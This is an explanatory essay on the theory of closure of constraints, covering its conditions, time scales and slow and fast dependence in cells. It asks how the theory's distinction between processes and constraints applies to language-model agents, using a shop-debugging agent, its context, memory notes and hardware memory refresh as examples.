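# Telling Processes from Constraints in Language-Model Agent Systems

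## What is being asked, and about which parts of a software agent?

Closure of constraints is a theory of how living things keep themselves going, and it rests on a distinction between processes and constraints. A process is a change that transforms, consumes or produces something, such as a chemical reaction or a flow of water. A constraint is a structure that channels a process and stays the same, in the respects that matter, over the time the process takes. According to the theory, an organism's constraints maintain one another, because the processes they channel build and repair other constraints of the same organism. Biologists and philosophers developed the theory for cells and organs. Language-model agents are an interesting kind of software to try it on, because they read their own earlier output, keep notes for later use and sometimes rewrite their own instructions. These activities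 create many loops, and it is difficult to say what sort of loops they are.

A block sliding down a ramp is a simple example of the distinction. Without the ramp, the block would fall straight down. The ramp makes it travel along the slope and end up somewhere else, while the ramp's own angle and surface stay almost unchanged. The ramp is therefore a constraint on the sliding. The sliding does not maintain the ramp, so a carpenter has to prop up the plank and replace the wood when it rots.

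Bich (2024), in *Biological Organization*, illustrates constraints with a pipe that carries water from a pond, over hills and a valley, to a distant tank. The pipe blocks most of the directions the water could move in, so the water reaches a place it would practically never reach by diffusion. A constraint in this sense both limits and enables. Bich's biological example is an enzyme, a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction. It holds the reacting molecules in place so that their reactive parts meet, which lowers the energy needed to start the reaction, and the reaction leaves it unchanged.

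So far the enzyme is like the pipe, but it differs in where it comes from. Proteins do not last long, so a cell has to keep making new ones. The reactions that make them depend on other enzymes, which also wear out. *Naturalizing relevance realization* describes the enzymes of a cell as enabling the flows that replenish the pool of enzymes. The amount of each enzyme can vary within bounds that let the whole metabolism continue. If the replenishing stops, the cell dies, whereas a ramp continues to exist even when nobody uses it.

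### From Kant to closure of constraints

Cuciniello (2026), in *What teleology (if any) does the Organisational Approach naturalise?*, traces this idea to Immanuel Kant's *Critique of the Power of Judgment* of 1790, where Kant called an organism a natural purpose, "both cause and effect of itself". Kant held that the parts of an organism produce and shape each other, whereas the parts of a watch suit the whole only because a watchmaker had the whole in mind beforehand. He did not believe that mechanical causes could account for this, and thought natural purpose was a way in which we have to judge organisms. The modern theorists want to give an ordinary causal account of how the parts produce each other, which Kant ruled out.

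By 1967, biologists were used to describing organisms as open systems, which live by exchanging matter and energy with their surroundings. Jean Piaget, better known as a psychologist, argued that year that an organism must also be closed in some respect if it is a system at all. *Genealogies of organizational closure* recounts how he reconciled the two ideas by placing openness and closure at different levels. Food and heat pass through the organism, but its organisation is closed in the sense that its components produce one another.

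The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen made the two planes into two kinds of cause, and gave them a notation, which Mossio (2013), in *Closure, causal*, sets out. Write *f*: A → B for a process in which *f* turns A into B. A is the material cause, the stuff that goes in. *f* is the efficient cause, which does the turning, and Mossio describes it as a constraint on the flow from A to B. Now something must have made *f*, and something must have made the maker of *f*, and there seems to be no end to it. Rosen ended it with three mappings:

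- metabolism, *f*: A → B
- repair, *φ*: B → *f*
- replication, B: *f* → *φ*

Here *f* makes B, B makes *φ*, and *φ* makes *f*. The environment supplies A, and every efficient cause comes from inside the system. Rosen called this closure to efficient causation, and held that all organisms, and no other material systems, have it.

Letters and arrows leave out energy, and an organism that does not constantly spend energy falls apart. Kauffman (2003), in *Molecular autonomous agents*, brings it in by way of the concept of work. Kauffman adopts a definition of work as the constrained release of energy into relatively few degrees of freedom, that is, into few of the ways in which things could move. The molecules of a hot gas fly about in all directions; a cylinder with a piston in it turns their motion into a push in one direction. Kauffman then asks where the cylinder came from. Somebody had to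 do work to build it, and more work to put the piston inside. So it typically takes work to make constraints, and constraints to make work. (Only typically, because a system that starts with energy to spare may form constraints as it runs down.)

A cell does both. It uses energy to make lipids, which settle into a membrane, and to link amino acids into an enzyme. In Kauffman's example, two small molecules in the cell could react in any of three ways, and the enzyme speeds up only one of those reactions. A product of that reaction may then drift to a channel in the membrane and open it. This lets in ions, which can lead the cell to build more constraints. The process continues until the cell has made a rough copy of itself. A steam engine also runs in a very regular cycle, but that cycle does not build new engine parts such as cylinders.

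An enzyme must stay unchanged while it channels a reaction, yet the cell must keep making and replacing enzymes, or there is no circle. Both are possible because the enzyme is stable on one time scale and not on another. The definition of a constraint that Bich takes from Mossio, Bich and Moreno (2013) already ties stability to the time scale of the channelled process. In 2015, Maël Montévil and Matteo Mossio extended time scales to the whole circle in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*. An enzyme that does not change during a reaction is itself the product of a different process, which has its own time scale and is channelled by another constraint. *Scaffolding layered control architectures through constraint closure* restates their conditions for closure, which are that each constraint in a set depends on another and also helps to generate another. Biologists could now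 trace the circle link by link, where Kant and Piaget had described it as a whole.

### One task, followed through an agent

A language model is a program that continues text. Given the words "Elephants don't play", for example, ChatGPT adds "chess" (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024, *Transforming Agency*). A language-model agent is a language model run in a loop by a program that gives it tools, instructions and stored information. Suppose the owner of an online shop asks such an agent to find out why some customers pay for delivery twice.

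The request goes first to the scaffold, the ordinary program code around the model. The scaffold assembles a text that begins with standing instructions, which a developer wrote some months ago. They state what the agent is for, which tools it has, and what it must not touch. Notes from the memory store, the files or database that outlast any single task, come next. A note from last week says that the tests for the shop's code fail unless somebody starts the test database first. The owner's request comes last. This whole text is the context, the text that the model can read at a given step.

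Separate software splits the context into tokens, each a word or part of a word, and replaces each token with a number. The model puts these numbers through a long series of multiplications and additions with its weights, the billions of numbers set in training that determine how it turns input into output. This produces a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. A selection rule picks one token, usually one with a high score, and appends it to the context. The computation then runs again on the longer context, so a reply of five hundred tokens takes five hundred rounds.

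The program can avoid reprocessing the entire context in every round by reusing earlier results. At each layer of the network, the model computes two lists of numbers for each token, a key and a value. When the model computes a later token, it compares that token with the keys of the earlier ones, and the result determines how much of each earlier value to take in. In the usual design, a token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it, so later tokens cannot change them. The program therefore stores them in the key-value cache and, in each round, computes entries only for the newest token. If the cache is lost, it can be recomputed from the same weights and tokens, which takes some time and produces at most small rounding differences.

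In the shop's case, the first output is a request, in a format the scaffold recognises, to search the shop's code for the word "delivery". The model cannot run the search itself, so the scaffold runs it, appends the results to the context and calls the model again. The next output might be a request to open a particular file, and the one after that a command to start the test database, which the agent would be unlikely to have issued without last week's note. The model keeps nothing between calls. Any continuity comes from the scaffold, which passes the growing context back in each time. The computer that hosts the model may or may not keep the cache between calls.

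After a few dozen calls, the context may be close to the model's length limit. The scaffold then has the model write a summary, replaces most of the text with it, and continues. Developers call this compaction. Eventually the agent finds that two parts of the code each add the delivery charge, deletes one of them, runs the tests, and reports to the owner. Before it stops, it saves a new note of where the shop's code calculates the charge.

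Everything from the owner's request to the final report is one inference run, meaning one continuous use of a model on a task, from first input to last output, without retraining. The weights don't change during the run. By the end, the context is many times longer, or compaction has replaced most of it. The memory store contains a new note, which will be in the context when next week's run starts.

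### Why finding a loop settles nothing

Causal circles are easy to find in the shop's agent. The model's output goes into a tool, and the tool's output goes back into the model. There is also a longer circle, in which a run writes notes that affect later runs, which write more notes. If closure required only a circle of causes, the agent would qualify.

A thermostat also works in a loop. The room's temperature controls the switch, the switch controls the heater, and the heater changes the temperature, but none of these steps builds or repairs the thermostat. *Circularities, Organizations, and Constraints in Biology and Systems Theory* (Bich, 2016) distinguishes two kinds of circularity. In one, the output of each part is the input of the next, as in Bich's example of a computer's operations. In the other, which Bich calls generative, the system also produces the things that carry out the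 operations. To tell the two apart in a diagram of arrows between parts, one has to know which arrows represent something passing through and which represent something that channels it.

The same problem arose in biology. *A Tale of Two Principles* reports that Mossio, Montévil and Alvaro Moreno found both Rosen's account of closure and that of the biologist Francisco Varela too abstract to clearly separate an organism from a candle flame or the water cycle. In the water cycle, each stage brings about the next, but all are stages of the same water, and the water does not raise the mountains that send it back downhill. A flame is a harder case because its heat melts and draws up the wax it burns. In *What Makes Biological Organisation Teleological?*, Mossio and Bich (2014) argue that a circular system determines itself only if it constrains itself. They leave open whether self-organising physical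 systems like flames do this in some simpler form.

*Genealogies of organizational closure* accepts that tool use, persistent memory and in-context learning give agents a kind of circularity, but denies that these loops regenerate the constraints that make them possible. That may well be right. However, the claim is about the architecture as a whole, and one can check it only after settling what the constraints in an agent are.

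*A Matter of Time* (2026) treats something as a constraint only relative to a process, a time scale and an organisation that benefits, so an agent's parts cannot simply be sorted into constraints and processes. It advises anyone who looks for closure to separate constraints from faster processes first. Cuciniello's example is the outer membrane of an amoeba, which is a long-lived constraint on what enters and leaves the cell but also a process, since the cell's molecules rebuild it continuously. The note about the test database looks rather similar, because one run produced it and it then guided another run without changing. The context is harder to classify, because it affects the choice of every token and every token makes it longer. The weights do not change while the shop's agent works, but nothing the agent does in that time helps to make them. So for each part of the agent, one has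 to ask whether it channels a change, and which one, or is simply what is changing. If it does channel a change, one also has to ask whether it stays the same for long enough, relative to that change, to count as a constraint.

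## What makes something a constraint rather than a process?

In their 2015 paper, Montévil and Mossio gave exact conditions for both halves of this question: whether a part channels some change, and whether it stays the same for long enough to count. They start from a particular process, in which some A turns into some B, and a time scale τ (the Greek letter tau), which for the moment can mean roughly how long the process takes. A candidate C is a constraint on that process at τ if it meets two conditions:

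- Condition I: over the time scale τ, the process goes differently under C's influence than it would without C.
- Condition II: over the same time scale, the aspects of C that make this difference stay the same.

When bread is baked in a loaf tin, the flour and the tin both affect the loaf, so both meet condition I. Flour fails condition II because baking turns it into something else. The tin shapes the loaf and still has its own shape when it comes out of the oven, so it is a constraint on the baking. The tin may get scratched, but condition II covers only the relevant aspects, and the scratch doesn't affect the loaf. The kitchen clock also survives unchanged, but it fails condition I because the bread would bake the same without it.

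Montévil and Mossio describe both conditions in terms of symmetry. In physics, a symmetry is a change that makes no difference, as when a plain disc looks the same after a quarter turn. Condition I requires an asymmetry, because adding or removing C must change the process. Condition II requires the relevant aspects of C to be the same after moving forward by τ, which is a symmetry in time.

*Closure of Constraints and the Individuation of Causal Systems in Biology* (El-Hani, Coutinho and Leite, 2025) uses an older wording from 2013, which puts conservation first. The later order is more practical, because we have to know what difference C makes before we can tell which of its aspects to check. The 2013 wording also demands slightly less, since it requires only that the process itself leave the constraint unaffected. If a farmer digs up half of a water pipe while the water is running, the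 pipe still passes the 2013 test, because the water has not affected it. But it fails condition II as worded above, which requires the relevant aspects to stay the same whatever threatens them.

Both conditions have to hold at the same τ. A lit match dropped into dry grass greatly changes the field within an hour, but by then the match has burned up. Over a thousandth of a second the match hardly changes, but it also does almost nothing to the field. There is no time scale at which it meets both conditions, so it starts the fire but isn't a constraint on it. A strip of bare earth across the field meets both conditions, because it lasts as long as the fire does and determines where the fire stops.

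### Blood vessels, enzymes, the heart and ATP

Blood vessels are the easiest of the biological cases. El-Hani and colleagues report that a human body has about 5.6 litres of blood, which circulates three times a minute, so one circuit takes about twenty seconds. Without vessels, oxygen would have to diffuse through the tissues, and most cells would not get it in time. During those twenty seconds, the vessels stretch a little with each pulse, but the connections between them stay the same. In *The Identity of Organisms in Scientific Practice*, Montévil and Mossio (2020) count two vascular systems as the same constraint if their vessels have the same topology, or pattern of connections, and carry oxygen and nutrients to the cells and waste away from them. They treat limited differences in quantity as negligible.

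An enzyme is harder to classify because it changes while it works. It binds the reacting molecules, shifts its shape around them, and may briefly form a chemical bond with one of them. By the time the reaction is complete and the product is free, the enzyme has returned to its original state. Over days it changes again, because the cell breaks it down. An enzyme therefore counts as a constraint only within a range of time scales. El-Hani and colleagues note that its relevant properties change on scales both shorter and longer than that of catalysis.

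Whether the heart is a constraint or a process depends on which of its features one means and which change those features are supposed to channel. Its pumping is a process, because the heart changes shape about once a second and burns fuel to do so. The arrangement of its chambers and one-way valves is a constraint on blood flow, because it directs the blood and lasts for years, while the blood passes through in seconds.

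Cells split ATP, a small molecule, to release energy, and they rebuild it at nearly the same rate. A muscle that contracts by splitting ATP therefore keeps a nearly steady supply, whereas baking uses up flour. The physiologists Sharma and Stanley, writing in *Physiology News*, put the heart's ATP content at about 4 micromoles per gram and its use at rest at about 0.25 micromoles per gram per second. At that rate, each gram of heart uses about 15 micromoles in a minute, nearly four times as much as it contains, and at the end it still contains about 4. Even intense exercise, which uses ATP several times as fast, does not deplete it.

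In a description of a single contraction of the heart muscle, ATP is an input that the contraction consumes. In a description of how the muscle grows over some weeks, the level of ATP might be a standing condition, which affects the growth but does not change. The two descriptions are compatible because they concern different processes and different aspects of ATP (particular molecules in the first, their concentration in the second).

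### What τ measures

The ATP figures also help to explain τ. Suppose the heart splits its ATP molecules at random, a sixteenth of the stock every second. (Dividing 4 by 0.25 gives 16 seconds, which Sharma and Stanley call the mean turnover time.) The fraction of the original ATP molecules still unsplit after *t* seconds is then e^(−*t*/16), which is 37 per cent after 16 seconds, 14 per cent after 32 and 5 per cent after 48. The curve approaches zero without reaching it, so the process has no definite end, but the 16 seconds still measures how fast it goes. In general, if a quantity decays as e^(−*t*/τ), τ is its characteristic time, and Montévil and Mossio understand the time scale of a process in this sense.

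How long a constraint must stay unchanged need not have much to do with how long the process continues overall. A river may have run for ten thousand years, while the water in it takes a few weeks to get from the source to the sea. To channel that water, the riverbed has to keep its shape for those few weeks. If it had to keep its shape for as long as the river existed, no riverbed would be a constraint, since rivers shift their beds.

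The same kind of constant can describe how a constraint wears out. The conditions require comparing the time scale of the process, τ, with how long the relevant aspects of the constraint persist. Numerical tests are needed to determine how much longer than τ they must last.

### Dependence and closure

Enzymes wear out, and the cell needs ribosomes to replace them. Ribosomes are molecular machines that build proteins by following instructions copied from the genes. An enzyme depends on ribosomes because they channel the process that produces it. More generally, one constraint depends on another when the second channels a process that produces or repairs the relevant aspects of the first. El-Hani and colleagues call the second constraint "enabling", and Montévil and Mossio call it "generative".

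A constraint can depend on another constraint that acts on a slower or faster process than it does. Many enzymes complete a reaction in thousandths of a second, while a ribosome typically needs several seconds or more to build a protein. Enzymes depend on ribosomes to build them, and this dependence is called slow because ribosomes act on a slower process than enzymes do. Ribosomes also depend on enzymes, because they contain long strands of RNA whose building blocks come from reactions that fast enzymes channel. This dependence is called fast because those enzymes act on faster processes than the ribosome does.

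The enzyme also depends directly on ribosomes, since they produce it with no intermediate step. The ribosome depends only indirectly on the enzymes that make the building blocks, because other enzymes have to join the blocks into a strand. It depends directly on those other enzymes.

A set of constraints has overall closure if each member depends directly on at least one other member, and at least one other member depends on it. Under this definition, the combined constraints of two bacteria at opposite ends of a dish have overall closure, even though the bacteria have nothing to do with each other. Montévil and Mossio therefore define strict closure, which also requires that the set cannot be split into two sets that are each closed. The combined set fails this requirement because each bacterium's constraints already form a closed set.

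A constraint can interact with a closed set without belonging to it. In the diagram that El-Hani and colleagues reproduce from the 2015 paper, five constraints are linked by dependencies, but only three form the closed set. Of the other two, one supports a member of the set but depends on none of them, and the other depends on the set but supports nothing in it. These two connect the system to other systems.

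Unlike the stages of the water cycle, the constraints in the loop also do not have to pass material to one another. An enzyme that helps to make a ribosome, for example, does not become part of it. Loaiza, Trasmundi and Steffensen (2020) argue in *Multiscalar Temporality in Human Behaviour* that if one constraint deteriorates, the trouble spreads around the loop because a series of channelling actions stops. This can happen even where there is no flow of matter or energy to interrupt.

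### Why a ring needs both slow and fast dependence

A constraint must outlast the process it channels, but it need not be produced by something slower than itself. A blacksmith can forge an iron trellis in an afternoon, and the trellis then guides the growth of a pear tree for twenty years. Condition II compares how long the trellis keeps its shape with how long the tree takes to grow, regardless of how long the trellis took to make.

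This mistake can also appear in summaries of the theory. In *Scaffolding layered control architectures through constraint closure*, Stuart Wilson and Tony Prescott write as if each member of a closed set depended on a slower constraint and generated a faster one. This is impossible in a ring, because following each constraint to the slower one it depends on would eventually lead back to the first, which would have to be slower than itself. The paper's model does not contain this mistake, since it has a fast process and a slow one that constrain each other.

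Montévil and Mossio showed that closure needs both kinds of dependence, and we can see why with a little arithmetic. A closed set always contains a ring. If we start at any member and keep moving to one that it directly depends on, we must eventually return to a constraint we have already visited, because the set is finite. We can number the constraints in this ring C₁ to Cₙ, so that each depends on the next and Cₙ depends on C₁. Let τᵢ be the time scale of the process that Cᵢ channels.

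What produces C₁ is the process that C₂ channels. So C₁ acts at τ₁, and its production happens at τ₂. The difference between the scale of its action and the scale of its production is τ₁ − τ₂. For C₂ the difference is τ₂ − τ₃, and for the last constraint it is τₙ − τ₁. Now add them up:

(τ₁ − τ₂) + (τ₂ − τ₃) + … + (τₙ − τ₁) = 0

Every τ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the differences always sum to zero. Unless they are all zero, some must be positive and some negative. A negative difference means that the constraint's production is slower than the process it acts on, which is slow dependence, and a positive difference means fast dependence.

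Only a ring in which every difference is zero would escape this, and condition II appears to rule it out. The constraints in such a ring would all act on, and be produced by, processes with the same time scale, so each would be in production during the period when it had to stay unchanged.

Three constraints that act on processes of 1, 10 and 100 hours make a convenient example:

| Constraint | Time scale of the process it channels | Depends on | Time scale of the process that produces it | Difference | Dependence |
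|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C₁ | 1 hour | C₂ | 10 hours | −9 hours | slow |
| C₂ | 10 hours | C₃ | 100 hours | −90 hours | slow |
| C₃ | 100 hours | C₁ | 1 hour | +99 hours | fast |

C₁ and C₂ each depend on something slower. C₃ is the slowest of the three, so the ring can close only if C₃ depends on something faster. A different order or different numbers would change where the differences occur, but the slowest constraint would always have to depend on a faster one.

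The heart and lungs seem to be an exception, because they depend on each other and work at similar rhythms, so one might expect no difference between their timescales. Cuciniello replies that each organ, as a cause, belongs to a slower scale than its effect on the other. The heart makes possible the production of lung cells, which compose the lungs on a faster scale, and the lungs do the same for the heart. This reply is reasonable, but it depends on counting the organs and their cells as separate constraints. The differences could not be calculated this way if the list contained only "heart" and "lungs".

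### How something fast can maintain something slow

In the example, C₃ has to keep its relevant aspects for more than 100 hours. The process that maintains it, which C₁ channels, has a time scale of 1 hour, so it can run about a hundred times in 100 hours. C₁ doesn't last that long, because it comes from a 10-hour process. If the system has many C₁s and replaces them at random with a 10-hour time constant, the fraction of the originals left after 100 hours is e^(−10), or about one in 22,000. C₃ therefore depends on the system having about as many C₁s as before, doing about the same thing, rather than on any particular C₁.

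This is why fast dependence requires a statistically steady stream of fast activity. Single events may vary a good deal, as long as their average rate and effects do not drift. If a hundred independent repairs each contribute a slightly different amount, the relative variation in their total is only a tenth of the variation in one repair. A slow drift is more serious because averaging does not remove it. If the repairs became a little rarer every day, the maintenance of C₃ would differ between the start and end of the 100 hours.

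Loaiza and colleagues allow for this by distinguishing two ways a constraint can stay the same. A hinge stays the same by keeping its structure. A population of short-lived structures can stay the same if similar ones keep replacing those that perish, so even a constraint that degrades quickly can act on a slower process. In their example, builders shout "slab" or "pillar" to each other. Each shout is over almost at once, but the next "slab" is similar enough to have the same effect. The shouts are slower than the hand movements they guide and faster than the building work they coordinate.

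Wilson and Prescott argue that for the slow process to register the fast one, some product of the fast process must accumulate. They illustrate this with a simulation by Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan. Each of a thousand simulated creatures has twenty genes, set to 1, 0 or a question mark, and only the state with twenty 1s counts as fit. In each of a thousand trials during its life, a creature can guess by setting its question marks at random to 1 or 0. Without guessing, a random creature has about one chance in a million of being fit, and a near miss counts as no fitter than any other failure, so selection has no differences in fitness to act on. When about half of the genes start as question marks, the population converges within about a hundred generations on creatures that have only 1s and question marks, and these regularly find the fit state.

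Each guess lasts for a single trial, and the creatures do not inherit it. But the guessing works the same way in every generation, and it changes the course of selection. *Scaffolding layered control architectures through constraint closure* therefore counts learning as a constraint at the time scale of generations, where it meets both conditions. The simulation clearly illustrates how something fast can channel something slow. It is less informative about closure, because the programmers wrote the guessing rule, and nothing inside the simulation has to produce or maintain it.

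A trellis does not need continual production. Its dependence on the blacksmith's hammer is fast, because forging takes hours and a tree takes years to grow, but one afternoon of forging is enough for as long as the trellis lasts. Continual production is needed when a slow constraint wears out and the system has to outlast it. Organisms are nearly always in this position, since their parts degrade all the time. For things that hardly degrade, a single fast event may be all the production there is, and the dependence then lies mostly in the past.

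### Does the distinction exist only in the description?

A cell membrane constrains what enters the cell and is also a process of continual rebuilding, so the distinction between constraint and process may come from the observer. Philosophers who take processes to be more basic than things have a general reason to suspect this. In their 2018 manifesto for a processual philosophy of biology, John Dupré and Daniel Nicholson hold that the living world consists of processes at many time scales, and that what we call things are processes that remain stable for long enough to look like things. On this view, a constraint is a slow process. *Studying self-organisation across the biosphere with process-enablement graphs* (2024) argues that constraints are processes because they change over other time scales "like any other process", and that closure of constraints is therefore a special case of closure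 of processes.

The philosopher Kathryn Nave reaches a similar view from within the theory. According to *Modeling non-dual awareness via constraint closure* (Ward, 2026), she holds that constraints are inherently unstable and that a living system persists by constantly repairing and replacing them, rather than by preserving a fixed pattern. This is compatible with condition II, which requires an enzyme to stay the same only for as long as a reaction takes. If the enzyme never fell apart, the cell would not need to replace it, and the enzyme would have depended on ribosomes only when it was made, as the trellis depended on the hammer.

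The two conditions define a role that something plays relative to a process and its time scale, so they are compatible with everything being a process. Whether something plays that role is a matter of fact once someone names the process and the time scale. Speed is relative in the same way. A passenger on a train is at rest relative to the seat and moving at 200 kilometres an hour relative to the platform, and there is no fact about how fast the passenger is moving until someone names a reference point. If the process is the transport of oxygen over twenty seconds, the vessels make a difference to it and their pattern of connections does not change. Blocking a vessel would test the first claim, and comparing the network before and after would test the second.

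Bich adds that in classical mechanics the word "constraint" often named a descriptive device. A physicist who wants to know how a bead slides along a wire stipulates that the bead stays on it, rather than calculating the forces from all the atoms in the wire. In that use, the constraint supplies information that the equations of motion lack. In the theory of biological organisation, the word refers to the wire itself, a structure with a causal role in the system. This clarifies how the theory's use of the word differs, but it does not by itself show that investigators will always agree on which structures have that role.

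And they do have some freedom. Nothing in nature dictates that one must study the transport of oxygen over twenty seconds. Somebody who wants to know why more blood reaches the legs during a sprint has to treat the widths of the vessels as relevant, and the widths change during the sprint. The pattern of connections would still be a constraint on this process, but the widths would be part of what is changing. Bich reports the criticism that there is no single agreed way to pick out constraints in practice, so that whether a system has closure would depend on what one is trying to explain. The critics ask for more worked examples that would show otherwise, which seems a fair request. (Justin Garson's objection is a separate one, that closure is too easy to achieve.)

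Closure leaves the investigator much less of this freedom than a single constraint does. Each constraint in a ring must act on one process and be the product of another, and the investigator has to find both relations in the same system. To show that an enzyme makes a difference to a process and that it stays the same, the investigator must use the time scale of that one process for both. The same part of the system must also fill both roles. If the investigator shows only that the body renews the inner lining of the blood vessels, then the lining, rather than the connections between the vessels, has to be what makes the difference to the next process. An investigator who describes the system more finely may well find more constraints, or different ones, but the claims in each description could turn out false.

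*Studying self-organisation across the biosphere with process-enablement graphs* avoids the problem of shifting roles by dropping the distinction between processes and constraints and working only with closure of processes. The drawback, which the paper acknowledges, is that candles, tornadoes and the water cycle have closure of processes too. That may be an advantage for a survey of self-organisation in general, but anyone who wants to know what sets organisms apart from candles still has to say what makes closure of constraints a special case, which requires the two conditions or something very like them.

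### Closure with and without a clock

Researchers also disagree about how to include time in the description of a whole ring. If enzymes come from ribosomes and ribosomes come from enzymes, this raises the question of which came first, and whether each can really be the cause of the other. Cuciniello defends an approach that goes back to Rosen, which considers an interval long enough for every constraint to have had its effect and leaves out the order in which the effects occurred. The result is a network of dependencies across time scales, with no before and after. Asking whether C₁ acts before or after C₂ would assume that they act on the same time scale, but one of them may act continuously while the other comes and goes many times.

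This description keeps the time scales and omits only clock time. That suits the derivation above, which uses how long each process lasts, not when it happens. Cuciniello also limits the method to organisations whose relations stay the same, such as the physiology of an adult animal. When a tadpole loses its gills and grows lungs, its organisation changes, so the description must also include which organisation came first and how it led to the next.

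In *A Matter of Time*, Amahury López-Díaz and Carlos Gershenson want to include time in the account of closure from the beginning. They hold that closure necessarily unfolds in time in any physical system whose parts decay, because its constraints act, decay and re-form on different time scales. They also invoke Varela's 1975 argument that the two sides of a self-referring system can only be grasped alternately. An enzyme acts on other molecules when it speeds up a reaction, and is itself acted on when a ribosome assembles it. A diagram shows both roles side by side, but the molecule occupies them at different times. Research on "metabolic closure", as *Genealogies of organizational closure* recounts, had already brought time into the analysis and reopened the question of how Rosen's closure could work as a dynamic process.

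A diagram that doesn't show timing can leave out something vital. Suppose a constraint wears out with a time constant of 100 hours, and a repair takes one hour and restores it completely. If a repair comes every 10 hours, the constraint never falls below about 90 per cent of its original condition. If a repair comes every 1,000 hours, less than a hundredth of one per cent remains by the time it arrives, and the constraint has long since stopped channelling anything. The two cases have the same arrows and the same time scales of wear and repair, and differ only in how often repairs happen. Cuciniello's method can assume regular repairs because it applies to organisations that already maintain themselves, but it cannot show that a system is one of them.

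*A heterogenetic theory of living systems* (2026) offers a mathematical way to keep both descriptions. It represents the state of a system by a field φ, a quantity with a value at every point in space, and the constraint by a boundary within that field. An operation 𝒜 stands for everything that the system does to the field. If one freezes any slow change in 𝒜 itself, closure means that 𝒜(φ) = φ. The field goes through the whole operation and comes out as it went in, and so does the boundary that channelled it. Next, one lets 𝒜 change slowly. The equation still holds at each moment, but for a slightly different φ, so the system passes through a continuous family of closures. (The paper also uses the letter τ, but for the clock that governs the slow change in 𝒜, not for the characteristic time of a process.)

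For gradual change this is an attractive compromise, since Cuciniello's timeless ring becomes a snapshot of the unfolding system that López-Díaz and Gershenson describe. But the operation must change slowly enough for the field to settle before the operation has changed much. Whether a tadpole loses its gills slowly enough would need measurement. López-Díaz and Gershenson make a similar demand of every closure diagram. A diagram identifies candidates for the causal roles, but showing that a particular system fills them requires evidence about its materials, its timing, and its response to intervention.

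## What is a time scale in software, and how wide must the gap be?

Montévil and Mossio developed their conditions for a constraint using blood and enzymes as examples, where matter flows and something else directs the flow. A program that sorts a list of customers by surname moves almost no matter. So before asking how long a program or a file stays the same, we have to ask whether it can be a constraint.

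The definition applies beyond its examples. The process can be the sorting of a list, and the candidate constraint can be the sorting program. Without the program, the list would keep its old order, and the program's text is the same before and after the sorting.

We can also describe the same events physically. Current flows through the computer and its energy ends up as heat. The two lists and the program are patterns of electric charge, and the program affects the current's path. Montévil and Mossio accept having two accounts of one thing. They note that one can describe the vascular system as a smooth tube or as many cells arranged in a tube, and that the constraint is generally the same either way. The two accounts of the sorting program agree as long as the hardware works as designed, so one can usually apply the conditions to files and steps without describing any currents.

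### Programs and running programs

Computing has its own meaning for the word "process". A program is a list of instructions, usually in a file, and a process is one execution of that program, with its own area of memory and a record of which instruction comes next. Somebody who opens a text editor twice has one program and two processes. "Running program" is a less ambiguous name for a process in this sense.

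A running program contains both constraints and processes. Part of its memory holds the instructions, which the operating system usually protects against changes. Another part holds the data, which may change millions of times a second. The instructions are a candidate constraint, and the changes in the data are the process they channel.

Files also differ from flour in that reading them does not use them up. When a program compiles a report from a list of orders, the list affects the report and is still there afterwards, so it meets both conditions even though most people would call it an input. Similarly, a ribosome follows the instructions on messenger RNA to make a protein but does not consume the RNA. Montévil and Mossio therefore count both the messenger RNA and the ribosome as constraints on the protein's production. By the same reasoning, the list of orders is a constraint on the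 report. Condition II rules out much less in software than in a kitchen, because nearly every file that a program only reads will meet it. Whether such a file counts as a constraint therefore depends mostly on whether something else changes it, and how soon.

### Clock time and counted steps

Montévil and Mossio measure time scales in units of time, but for software one could also count steps. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, notes that a Turing machine, the abstract model behind digital computers, has no clock that measures real time, only transitions from one state to the next. *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025) describes a view that this distinguishes computers from living things, because pausing a digital computation doesn't affect it.

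Suppose the online shop's agent asks the owner at five on Friday afternoon whether it may delete some duplicate code, and the owner answers at nine on Monday morning. The wait adds 64 hours to the run but no calls to the model, and the context is the same text as on Friday. But a colleague may have edited the shop's code on Saturday, or the agent's login may have expired.

Which measure to use depends on what threatens the constraint. If the scaffold writes a summary every few hundred calls and a summary might leave out an instruction, it makes sense to count calls, because nothing happens to the instruction while the agent waits. If a colleague might edit the files at weekends, only clock time works. Many parts of an agent face both dangers, and for those one has to convert calls into hours at the speed the agent actually runs. In every case, the persistence of the constraint and the time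 scale of the process must be in the same unit.

A cell has much less freedom to pause. The neuroscientists Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru hold that in living systems computational time is physical time, and that digital systems only approximate this (*On Biological and Artificial Consciousness*, a recorded talk). The contrast is real but not absolute. An embryo can survive for years in a freezer, where its reactions and decay almost completely stop, but it has to be kept cold. A paused agent also depends on storage, since its context has to be kept in powered memory or on a disk.

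### What keeps a stored bit in place

The main memory of most computers stores each bit, a 1 or a 0, as the presence or absence of electric charge in a tiny cell. The charge leaks away, so a circuit called the memory controller has the memory chips restore it row by row, which is called refreshing. *An Experimental Characterization of Combined RowHammer and RowPress Read Disturbance* (2024) cites the industry standard for one common generation of memory, DDR4, which requires every row to be refreshed every 64 milliseconds. *EasyDRAM* (2025) gives 32 milliseconds for the newer DDR5. During a half-hour run, the memory that holds the agent's context may be refreshed more than 56,000 times without any change to the text.

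The relevant aspect of a cell is whether its charge counts as a 1 or a 0, which stays the same as the amount of charge varies. Reading, however, drains the cells in a row, and the chip must restore their charge before closing the row, as *Variable Read Disturbance* (2025) explains. Montévil and Mossio allow a constraint to change temporarily if it recovers its losses before the process it channels ends, but they do not accept something as a constraint merely because another process makes up for what it loses. Enzymes meet the recovery requirement when they release their product, and memory cells meet it at the end of each read.

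So a text that lasts for hours or days rests on a process that repeats every few hundredths of a second, which is a case of fast dependence. The dependence is also continual. If the power fails, most of the text is gone within seconds or minutes. Refreshing does not check the text, however. It restores whatever value it finds, so if a stray particle has turned a 0 into a 1, later refreshes will preserve the 1 just as reliably. (Many servers have separate circuits to catch such errors.)

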